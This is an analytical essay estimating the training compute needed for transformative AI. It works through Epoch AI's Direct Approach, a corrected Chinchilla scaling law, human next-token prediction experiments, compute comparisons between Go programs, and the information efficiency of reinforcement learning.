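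L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. If E is the entropy of the text, the reducible loss is the KL divergence that the judge needs.

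Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, a developer with a compute budget C gets the lowest loss with:

N = G × (C ÷ 6)^0.45

D = (C ÷ 6)^0.55 ÷ G

The exponents are β ÷ (α + β) and α ÷ (α + β), and G comes from the other constants and is about 1.34. A budget of 10^35 FLOP then pays for a model with 3.8 × 10^15 parameters and 4.3 × 10^18 training tokens:

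406.4 ÷ (3.8 × 10^15)^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (4.3 × 10^18)^0.28 ≈ 0.0020 + 0.0025 = 0.0045 nats per token

1.76 ÷ 0.0045 ≈ 390 tokens

An ideal judge would therefore recognise a language model trained with 10^35 FLOP after about 300 words.

The reducible loss falls very slowly as compute grows. When the developer divides the budget optimally, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)), where the exponent is about −0.15. The k-performance is inversely proportional to the loss, so it grows as C^0.15. Doubling the length of text that passes the test takes about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase in length takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and k-performance linear, but it is linear only on logarithmic axes.

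The compute estimate also depends on how confident the judge must be. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 90% reduces the compute a model needs to reach the same k-performance by 2.7 orders of magnitude.

### A human judge

No expert knows the exact probability of every word. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each piece of evidence moves a human judge in the right direction, but less far than it would move an ideal one. They call the ratio the slowdown factor and assume that it is constant. Epoch AI's median value is 53:

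390 × 53 ≈ 20,600 tokens

(The product uses unrounded figures.) On these numbers, a model trained with 10^35 FLOP could write about 15,000 words before an expert was 90% sure the author wasn't a person.

The slowdown factor, which assumes that experts are slow to notice evidence, lowers the estimate by 11 orders of magnitude. For an ideal judge to need 20,600 tokens, the model would have to use about 10^46 FLOP. The assumption also weakens the argument that indistinguishability implies competence. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence would have the same average reading time. With a slowdown of 53, that fraction is just under 2%, and a judge who misses the rest may also miss the weakness that makes the model a poor scientist.

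Sempere objects that judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it and decide faster. He also thinks people are likely to misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. His correction would work if the judges saw all the evidence but gave it too little weight, but it wouldn't help much if they overlooked most of it, because trusting the few clues they noticed more wouldn't reveal the ones they missed.

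He is also concerned about models that are nearly perfect but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. Suppose the whole reducible loss of 0.0045 came from tokens that no person would write, and the rest of the text was exactly like a human's. The first such token would appear after about 220 tokens on average. If the mistake were blatant, a human judge would notice it as quickly as an ideal judge would, so the k-performance would be 220 instead of 20,600.

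We can't rule this out from the scaling law, because it measures how well a model predicts text by people, while the judge has to recognise text by the model. When the two sets of probabilities differ only slightly, it makes little difference whose text is used. In the rain-and-snow example, the judge gets 0.0204 nats per token from human text and 0.0201 from the model's. But a model can predict human text very well and still occasionally produce something absurd.

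The slowdown factor of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective input, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges recognise a model's writing. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that would provide some. After plenty of practice, volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn more for deciding quickly and for being right about as often as they claimed. Comparing their reading times with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor, and repeating the test with other models and kinds of text would show whether it is constant.

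Chinchilla would suit this experiment because the scaling law directly predicts its loss. With the published constants, its reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to tell its text from human writing, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380. If practised readers could tell after 100 tokens, the slowdown would be about 14 instead of 53, and the compute requirement would rise by almost four orders of magnitude. Current chatbots would be less suitable because reinforcement learning gives them habits that people can learn to spot.

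### What the poll implies

Epoch AI's staff also guessed k, the number of tokens a transformative model would have to write without the judge being able to tell its text from a human's. Their median was about 21,000 tokens, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000. They started from the length of a scientific paper, which averaged 8.4 pages in 2014, or about 5,600 tokens at 500 words a page and three quarters of a word per token. The median is therefore nearly four papers long. If one paper were enough, the compute requirement would fall from 10^35 to about 10^31.3 FLOP.

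One could also argue for a much larger k, because a paper is the result of months of reading, failed attempts and discarded drafts, and most of the thinking never appears in it. The equations for a physical law may fit on one line, but whoever found them had to keep far more in mind. Cotra's horizons involve the same question of how much work the model must get right before anyone can judge the result, and in the Direct Approach the answer is a guess about k.

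The poll's 15th percentile for the slowdown factor was about 10, and its 85th percentile was about 290. With k at 20,600, the requirement is about 10^40 FLOP at the lower figure and about 10^30 FLOP at the higher one.

The 10^35 in the worked example is close to the middle of the resulting distribution because both inputs are near their medians. If the two guesses are independent and the law's constants are exact, the exponent follows a bell curve centred on 35 with a standard deviation of about 7. That puts 80% of the probability between 10^26 and 10^44 FLOP, and about 7% below 10^25, the size of the largest training run at the time. Barnett and Besiroglu adjust the distribution because no such run had produced transformative AI, and Epoch AI later shifted all of it lower because the method gives an upper bound.

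Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but theirs is hardly narrower. They argue more convincingly that experiments could reduce the uncertainty. Besides measuring the slowdown factor, researchers could apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and compare the predicted upper bounds with the compute that programs needed to master those games. This would test whether the method gives sensible values of k for games, but it would not settle how many pages of convincing science are enough.

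For its forecast, Epoch AI also allows for errors in the scaling law, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each of the two exponents, α and β. The worked example needs about 10^30 FLOP if both exponents are one standard deviation higher, and almost 10^42 FLOP if both are one standard deviation lower.

### An error in the scaling law

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

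Two things suggested that the original fit had failed. The published constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio it actually used for Chinchilla. The confidence intervals were also so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. One of the original authors later confirmed that the fit had failed because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants.

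The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which agrees with the other methods. The change in β matters most for the Direct Approach because it means the loss falls faster as the training data grows.

The table repeats the worked example with different sets of constants. The human judge always has a slowdown factor of 53.

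| Constants | Reducible loss at 10^35 FLOP (nats per token) | Tokens the judge needs at 10^35 FLOP | Compute for 20,600 tokens (FLOP) | Compute for ten times as much text (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.0045 | 20,600 | 10^35.0 | 6.5 |
| Chinchilla, with A = 306 | 0.0040 | 23,400 | 10^34.6 | 6.5 |
| Chinchilla, before rounding | 0.0041 | 22,800 | 10^34.7 | 6.5 |
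| Replication, 240 runs | 0.0016 | 59,900 | 10^32.4 | 5.6 |
| Replication, all 245 runs | 0.0008 | 121,000 | 10^31.1 | 5.1 |
| Separate fit to web text | 0.0016 | 57,400 | 10^32.5 | 5.7 |

The replication lowers the requirement by 2.6 orders of magnitude, to about 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP. With the same polled inputs, it also reduces the standard deviation of the distribution from about seven orders of magnitude to six.

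Epoch AI's forecasting page lists A = 306, but the Chinchilla paper has 406.4, so the page seems to contain a typing error. Using the wrong number in the forecast would have lowered the requirement only by a factor of about 2.3.

Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise constants in the source files of the Chinchilla paper, where β is 0.2849. They traced most of the visible mismatch between the law and the data to rounding β to 0.28. But using the precise constants lowers the compute requirement by only a factor of two. Almost all of the change in the requirement comes from the fitting program stopping too early.

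The five excluded runs matter much more. These models had the least training text for their size and unusually high losses, and the formula fits them badly. They make up only 2% of the data, but including them lowers the requirement by another factor of 20, so the forecast isn't firm. The lower estimate itself deserves little weight, because including these runs makes the standard error of B about five times as large as B.

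*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses constants fitted to DeepMind's runs on C4, a large collection of web pages. These constants give 10^32.5 FLOP, almost the same as the replication, even though the training text was different and another team did the fitting. The agreement makes it more likely that the published constants were the outlier. It is weaker evidence about how far the law can be extended, because both fits use models from the same project.

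### Extending the law a trillionfold

The largest models in DeepMind's fit had about 16 billion parameters, and no model in the fit was trained on more than about 500 billion tokens. A run at both limits would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The original worked example therefore extrapolates the law to at least two trillion times more compute than any run in the data, and the corrected one to at least five billion times more.

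Recent tests of extrapolation cover much shorter distances. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to the smaller DeepMind runs and uses it to predict the larger ones, up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer law on a collection of runs called Farseer. Their errors for the most distant models were about the same when both were fitted to the full set, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times larger than the newer law's when both were fitted to a more limited selection.

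DeepMind saw signs of this in its own data. On a logarithmic graph, the best loss for each amount of compute didn't follow a perfectly straight line, so projections from the smallest models differed from those from larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues left the curvature for future work. More generally, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in the formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

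The law's advice on dividing compute between model size and data has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbs the original analysis in various ways and finds that this advice is robust. But the Direct Approach depends on a less robust quantity, the gap between the loss and the entropy of human text when the two are almost equal.

That difference is only 0.0045 nats in the worked example. The original and corrected values of E differ by 0.12 nats, 27 times as much, and the corrected value has a standard error of 0.03. The replication took its data from a colour scale that can't show differences smaller than about 0.01. The runs therefore give very little direct evidence about the range where the judge would have to decide, and the estimate relies on the formula keeping the same form at differences this small.

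It also relies on E being the entropy of human text, but the fit can only show where the loss of this kind of model seems to level off. For instance, a model that can only take in a limited stretch of text might never learn some long-range patterns, however large it became. If that left its loss 0.03 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge would always recognise it after about 60 tokens on average, and a human judge after about 3,100. No amount of compute would then let it go undetected for 20,600 tokens, so the upper bound for this kind of model would be infinite, though a different architecture could still do better.

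### From internet text to scientific discovery

DeepMind's models learned mostly from web pages and books, and scientific papers might follow a different law. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the constants strictly apply only to the models and data used to fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on computer code, and found about the same best balance between model size and data for both. They didn't publish the full set of constants for either, so the result doesn't show how much reducible loss would remain on code or papers.

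Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code, 0.63 on arXiv papers and 0.86 on Hacker News discussions. These losses include the entropy of each kind of text, so the loss on discussions may be higher only because people write less predictably there.

Epoch AI's 2023 essay gives a reason to expect the law to carry over, arguing that skills learned from general text transfer well between language tasks. Its evidence is that GPT-4 achieved leading results on many of these tasks with little specialised training. That supports the idea that a model trained on the internet can learn to write papers, but it doesn't show that the model's loss on papers would follow the average loss down to a few thousandths of a nat. If developers have already used most of the scientific literature, additional training text will come from elsewhere, and the average loss could keep falling while the model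 hardly improves at science.

A more fundamental objection is that important papers contain something new, and a model could learn to write coherent papers without ever making a discovery. Language models write poems and programs that nobody has written before, so imitation training doesn't limit them to repeating what they have read. But average loss is a poor measure of whether they can make discoveries, because the decisive idea may take up only a few of a paper's thousands of tokens.

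At 0.0045 nats per token, the KL divergence over a 5,600-token paper is about 25 nats. In the extreme case, all of it could come from the discovery. The model would then match human scientists in every other respect but make the discovery only about once for every 10^11 times they did. There is no particular reason to expect a real model's errors to be so concentrated, and training on more science would probably improve its ideas as well as its prose. But a model that failed this way would still have exactly the average loss that the worked example requires. An expert who could see that the discovery was missing would reject its first paper, long before reading 20,600 tokens.

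## Why copying humans may cost more than other training

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, so the true requirement could be far lower. In a 2023 comment on Epoch AI's essay about compute and the future of AI, AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen argued that it probably is. The essay linked to a forecast whose distribution peaked near 10^35 FLOP. Larsen took the forecast to assume that developers would train transformative AI mainly by imitation. He thought imitation was very inefficient and expected developers to switch to a better method.

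Larsen reached his own figure by counting generations of models. GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-3, so reaching 10^35 FLOP would take five more jumps of that size. He thought two jumps was a more reasonable guess, which gives 10^29 FLOP.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay and co-wrote the paper behind the upper bound, replied that the distribution wasn't his own view. Because it described an upper bound, his own distribution was a few orders of magnitude lower, centred on 10^32 FLOP. He also thought GPT-4 was perhaps a thousand times beyond GPT-3, counting better algorithms as well as extra compute, so 10^32 was only about 2.3 jumps of that size away.

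Barnett and Larsen therefore nearly agreed on the number of jumps but disagreed about how large each jump is. With two jumps of Barnett's size, a thousandfold each, Larsen's estimate would be 10^31.

This exchange took place before Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the scaling law in 2024. Barnett's central estimate was three orders of magnitude below an upper bound of 10^35. The corrected bound is about 10^32.4, and the same reduction would put the central estimate at 10^29.4, close to Larsen's figure. Barnett might not apply the same reduction today, but its size now matters more than anything else they disagreed about. It depends on how much of the compute used to imitate people goes into learning details that don't affect the work.

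### What a perfect copy has to learn

A real scientist would fail the test that Barnett and Besiroglu derive from the scaling law, because the law describes how well a model predicts text by many authors. The judge is in effect comparing the model with an author picked at random.

Suppose a field has 1,000 equally common writing styles and one scientist always writes in the same one. Once the judge has read enough to recognise the style, the text is 1,000 times as likely to come from that scientist as from a random author. The judge stops at odds of 9 to 1, so she identifies the scientist easily, however good the science is. To pass, a model has to vary its style as much as the whole field does, even though a scientist needs only one style.

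A perfect copy also has to make people's mistakes as often as they do and know things that don't help with the work. For example, a paper's acknowledgements might include a grant number, which a model can predict only by remembering other papers from the same laboratory. A scientist who had never seen the number could do equally good research.

When a model is trained to predict scientific papers, each token in a grant number counts as much as each token in the main result. The average loss can therefore fall a lot without the model getting better at science.

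Suppose only a tenth of the difference between the model's text and human text affects the quality of the work, and that this share stays the same as models grow. A judge who cared only about quality would then accept ten times as much total difference. Under the corrected scaling law, that would lower the compute requirement by 5.6 orders of magnitude, from 10^32.4 to 10^26.8 FLOP, which is less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If only about 70% of the difference were irrelevant to quality, the requirement would still fall by three orders of magnitude.

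However, the bound already includes some of this discount. The slowdown factor of 53 assumes that a human judge misses or underrates most of the evidence, and much of what she misses is probably irrelevant to quality. Only differences that she would notice but that don't affect quality, such as an odd turn of phrase, justify a further reduction. Nobody has measured how many of these there are.

### Predicting people and doing their work

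Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes, such as "10403, 101, 103". Whoever wrote the list could choose 101 and 103 and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right gets 10403 first and has to factor it. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication takes a fraction of a second, while no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in any reasonable time.

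Ordinary text contains less extreme cases where predicting the text is harder than writing it. A scientist can read a result off an instrument and write it down, but a model has to predict what the instrument showed. An author may spend days on a paragraph, while the model gets one pass through its layers for each token. Predicting which mistake an author will make also takes more understanding than making it.

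Yudkowsky concludes that the task language models train on is harder than being a human. Critics in the comments on his essay objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Any task is harder than being human if the standard is perfection, and predicting text as well as a typical person can is clearly no harder than being a person. According to one reviewer, Yudkowsky then defended only the narrower claim that human abilities aren't enough to do the prediction task perfectly. That claim is true, but *Quick thoughts on language models* points out that it concerns the limit of performance, which larger versions of current models may never approach.

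The prime numbers do not affect the compute estimate. None of the models in DeepMind's scaling experiments could have factored large numbers, so their loss on such text was the same at every size. The fitted formula would count that loss as part of E, the loss that no amount of training removes, so the upper bound includes no compute for predicting such text. The extra compute for imitation comes instead from text that a larger model can learn to predict, but only slowly and with little benefit to its other work.

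### How well people predict text

If competence required very good prediction, people who write well should be good at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well people do this. Players on a website guessed each token of a random passage from a collection of web pages, seeing the right answer after each guess. Redwood recruited 60 people from its staff, its advisers and a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

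People guessing the next token in a text were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap may arise because tokens can be fragments of words, and people don't naturally think in fragments. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They also excluded the 6.3% of questions where the website gave players no way to enter the right answer.

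A single guess doesn't show how much probability someone gives to the other possibilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's loss. Players read up to 120 tokens and then saw two candidates for the next one, the real token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They rated how likely the first candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. From 54 people's answers on 120 passages, the researchers estimated that people's loss was higher than the small GPT-2's.

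This second result is less reliable. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally bad at putting numbers on their confidence, so the test may have understated their skill at prediction. But the small number of candidates per passage overstates any predictor's skill, by up to about 0.5 bits in Redwood's checks.

People read words more slowly when they don't expect them, so reading speed also gives evidence about how people predict text. This evidence doesn't depend on how well people use an unfamiliar website, which one could object is what both experiments measure. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, language models that predicted text better also matched people's reading times better. Since about 2022 the relationship has reversed, and the best predictors now match reading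 times worse.

Oh and Linzen think language models remember too much. A model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a word few readers would expect. A child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 models trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. The models also keep the whole text available, so they can still retrieve a minor character's name when the character returns after hundreds of pages of a long Russian novel.

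People write better than GPT-2 but predict text worse. As Shlegeris and colleagues explain, a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to assign a sensible probability to every plausible one. This supports the claim that being indistinguishable from a human takes much more than being as competent as one. It doesn't show how much compute developers could save by aiming only for competence, because people learn to write differently from language models, and developers don't know how to reproduce the way people learn.

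### The evidence from Go

Go is the best test of whether imitation uses more compute than necessary, because researchers have trained Go programs both by copying humans and by other methods, and can compare their strength by playing them against each other. Go players have ranks called dan, with higher numbers for stronger players. Professionals have a separate scale that starts near the top of the amateur one.

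Imitation alone produced a strong Go program. Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained a 12-layer network to predict experts' moves (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). It predicted 55% of them correctly, which matched the accuracy of a 6 dan human player. Without looking ahead, it won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a conventional program, and matched a much more advanced program that examined two million positions before each move.

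AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began the same way. Its training data came from 160,000 online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). The resulting network predicted 57% of expert moves, about as well as a 6 dan player could, but played at only about amateur 3 dan, worse than any of the people it had learned from.

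Copying humans may take more compute than other training, and a likely reason is that it minimizes average loss, which doesn't weight mistakes by how much they matter. A Go player can make a hundred good moves and lose the game with one blunder, but in training that blunder adds no more to the network's loss than a wrong guess between two equally good moves.

DeepMind then improved the network with RL by having it play against earlier versions of itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), this took one day and 10,000 batches of 128 games. The improved network won 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people. It also won 85% against Pachi, a strong open-source program, while a network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

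The sources above give no totals in FLOP, but DeepMind published enough detail for a rough calculation. The network had about 3.9 million parameters, and each of them does its work at all 361 points of the board. The rule of 6 operations per parameter therefore gives 8.4 × 10^9 FLOP for each position the network learns from. Counting repeats, it saw about 5.4 billion positions in the imitation stage:

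8.4 × 10^9 × 5.4 × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

The 1.28 million games of self-play, at about 200 moves each, took only about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 4% as much. DeepMind then trained a second network to estimate who was winning, using positions from another 30 million games of self-play. That brings the total for the version in its first paper to about 10^20 FLOP.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. For each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, and the network learned to choose the moves that this search favoured. Each simulation took about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP, and the shorter of DeepMind's two training runs included 4.9 million games in three days:

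4.9 × 10^6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 1.7 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

A more recent program, QZero, also learned from scratch, but without any search during training. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained it on 7 GPUs for five months, and it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. Assuming each GPU sustained 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, the run took roughly 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP.

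| Program | What it learned from | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's first network, without search | Human games | 5 × 10^19 | About amateur 3 dan |
| The same network after RL | Human games, then self-play | 2 × 10^18 more | Beats the first network in 80% of games |
| AlphaGo, as first published | Human games, then self-play | 10^20 | Professional, 1 to 3 dan |
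| QZero | Self-play | 10^21 to 10^22 | Comparable to AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Self-play | 3 × 10^22 | Won 100 games out of 100 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |

These figures don't support the idea that imitation is an inefficient way to reach a given strength. AlphaGo Zero used about 300 times as much compute as the first published AlphaGo, but it was also far stronger. A fairer comparison is with QZero, which used perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as AlphaGo to reach a similar level. Liu and Wang were trying to do without search, not to save compute, so someone trying to save compute could probably have used less. Even so, the human games seem to have saved AlphaGo a great deal of compute.

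Imitation couldn't go much further. DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after one day of self-play. More training on the same games would have made the network better at predicting those players' moves, but at best about as good at Go as they were. No amount of compute may have been enough to beat the world champion by imitation alone.

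DeepMind later used self-play from scratch in other games. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, and MuZero learned without being given the rules (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A program can therefore become superhuman at all of these games without copying anyone, but it is much less certain that one can do the same at science.

### Why developers start from human text

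Board games are unusually well suited to learning from scratch. A computer can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine each result, so no person has to judge it. Even two programs that play at random will finish a game with a winner, which gives them something to learn from at the start.

In most valuable work, an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. A language model with random weights would have to produce a correct answer by chance before it could learn from a reward. If the only correct answer is a particular sequence of 20 tokens, and the model picks each token at random from 32,000 possibilities, it will succeed about once in 10^90 attempts. Accepting a million different wordings would raise that only to once in 10^84. A model that has already learned from human text may get the answer right one time in a hundred, which gives RL correct answers to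 reinforce.

Human examples also contain more information than wins and losses do. The result of a Go game gives a program at most one bit, whether it won or lost. A record of an expert's game shows which of about 250 legal moves the expert chose each time, which is up to 8 bits per move, or 1,600 bits over 200 moves. Much of that information is predictable or irrelevant, but the raw total is far larger. AlphaGo Zero got more information from each game than the result alone by using search to work out a better move for every position, which took 1,600 simulations per move.

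Internet text also makes training less demanding because it records work people have already done. A paper may contain the result of years of experiments, and a model can process it in seconds. A system that had to rediscover chemistry by RL would need to run the experiments again or simulate them, and the FLOP in its training run would be only part of the resources required. So far, nobody has produced general ability this way. The language models that can do many kinds of work all began with a long stage of imitation.

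Imitation may be unable to teach some things, though, however much compute it gets. A person who joins a new field gets better at it over months, but the written record mostly shows the results of that learning. A developer could record a chess program's games as it improves from beginner to grandmaster through self-play, then train a language model to imitate the whole sequence. The language model might learn to play like a grandmaster, but it is much less clear that it could continue improving without further training and become as strong as the original program would have after millions more games.

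Optimistically, the model might learn to write out positions, search through possible moves in text and use what it finds to improve its judgement. If this doesn't work, 10^32.4 FLOP isn't an upper bound for jobs that involve learning over months. Some other kind of training would then have to follow imitation, even if imitation took no compute.

That combination worked well in AlphaGo, where a brief stage of RL made the imitation network much stronger. Barnett doesn't seem to expect imitation alone to be enough either. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he sees language models' remaining weaknesses as engineering problems that large-scale RL or self-play could solve within years.

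Go also offers some evidence against starting with human examples. AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version, used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began from human games. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. Habits learned from people may have limited Master, but it also used older hand-designed inputs, which may explain the loss instead. Master was also already stronger than any human player, and an AI that was similarly better than any human at science would be more than enough for transformative AI.

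### How much imitation is worth paying for

Larsen's objection could mean that perfect imitation wastes compute, or that any training by imitation does. There is good evidence for the first claim but only weak evidence for the second, and the scaling law shows how both can be true.

A model that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 nats. Under the corrected law, 1.8 nats of this are unavoidable, so training can remove about 8.6. A run of 10^24 FLOP removes more than 98% of that, leaving about 0.14 nats. The upper bound of 10^32.4 FLOP is 250 million times larger, and all the additional compute goes towards removing the last 2%.

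That 2% matters. If GPT-3 and GPT-4 had both followed this law, their losses would have differed by only about 0.1 nats, or 1% of the total that training can remove. But GPT-4 was much more capable. Most of the early improvement comes from learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Some of what a model learns later is reasoning it needs for difficult work, and the rest is details such as grant numbers and personal habits, but the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

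A developer therefore has to decide when to stop imitating and spend the remaining compute on something else. AlphaGo's developers could stop when the network was a decent amateur, because self-play took few resources and the rules of Go provided a perfect measure of success. Someone training an AI scientist would probably have to imitate for longer, since an experiment takes more time than a game and its value is harder to judge. If imitation could stop at 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^32.4, it would take about 250,000 times less compute. The total requirement would then depend mainly on how much RL a model of that size needs before it can do the work.

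## What reinforcement learning costs

A model that can already solve some problems after pre-training on human text can learn to solve more through reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on its own attempts. Each attempt teaches it very little, so the compute RL needs depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are. RL lowers the total compute requirement when attempts are short and a computer can check them, and it may have let developers use about ten times less compute for pre-training. For projects that would take a person weeks, RL may need more compute than pre-training.

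### One update

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a typical version of the method. A language model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 attempts at each. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the others at the same problem:

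advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.7, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in incorrect attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. It treats all the tokens in an attempt alike, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more likely too. The updated model then writes a new batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

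Each token takes only slightly more compute in reinforcement learning (RL) than in pre-training. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes the usual 6, or about 8 in total. RL uses a lot of compute because the model has to write so many tokens for each reward.

### At most one bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from each kind of training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Language models choose from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so learning the next one provides at most about 16 bits. A model that already knows how common each token is gets about 11 bits, and a well-trained model, which can predict much of the text, gets only about 3.

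A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American school maths competition. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, reinforcement learning provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pre-training.

The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. If its chance of success is p, the average information in bits is:

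−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A model that almost always fails learns little from failing again. Similarly, when all 16 attempts get the same reward, the advantage formula gives each one an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

| Chance of success | Information per attempt (bits) | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Almost all |
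| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.6% |

A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has to write about 1,000 attempts, or ten million tokens, for every group of attempts it can learn from. Making a model reliable also takes a lot of compute, for the same reason. Many practical uses need a success rate above 99%, as Ord points out, but a model already that good learns very little from each further attempt.

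Developers can save compute by choosing problems of the right difficulty. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. When the model can't solve a problem at all, *CoScale-RL* (2026) first collects worked solutions for the model to imitate, and uses RL only once the model sometimes succeeds.

Another option is to make more attempts at each problem. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 hours of chip time to find the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, up to about 512 on problems that the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, extra attempts helped mainly by finding rare successes.

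### Why so few bits can be enough

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. They made 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The resulting 1.6 million rewards contain at most 200 kilobytes of information. Pre-training provides about as much information in 550,000 tokens, the length of a few novels. Adding a few novels to pre-training data that already covers most of the internet should make little difference, but the RL clearly improved the model's maths.

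One reason is that the reward always concerns the task, while much of the information in text is useless for it. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Most of the 3 bits per token also come from choices no model could predict. Under the corrected scaling law, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has only about 0.2 of those bits left to learn.

The model may also already be able to solve a problem and only need to use the right method more often. Picking the best of eight methods takes only 3 bits. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, and found that the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time. Overall, about 13% of the trained model's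 attempts used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though some of these methods might have appeared in a larger sample.

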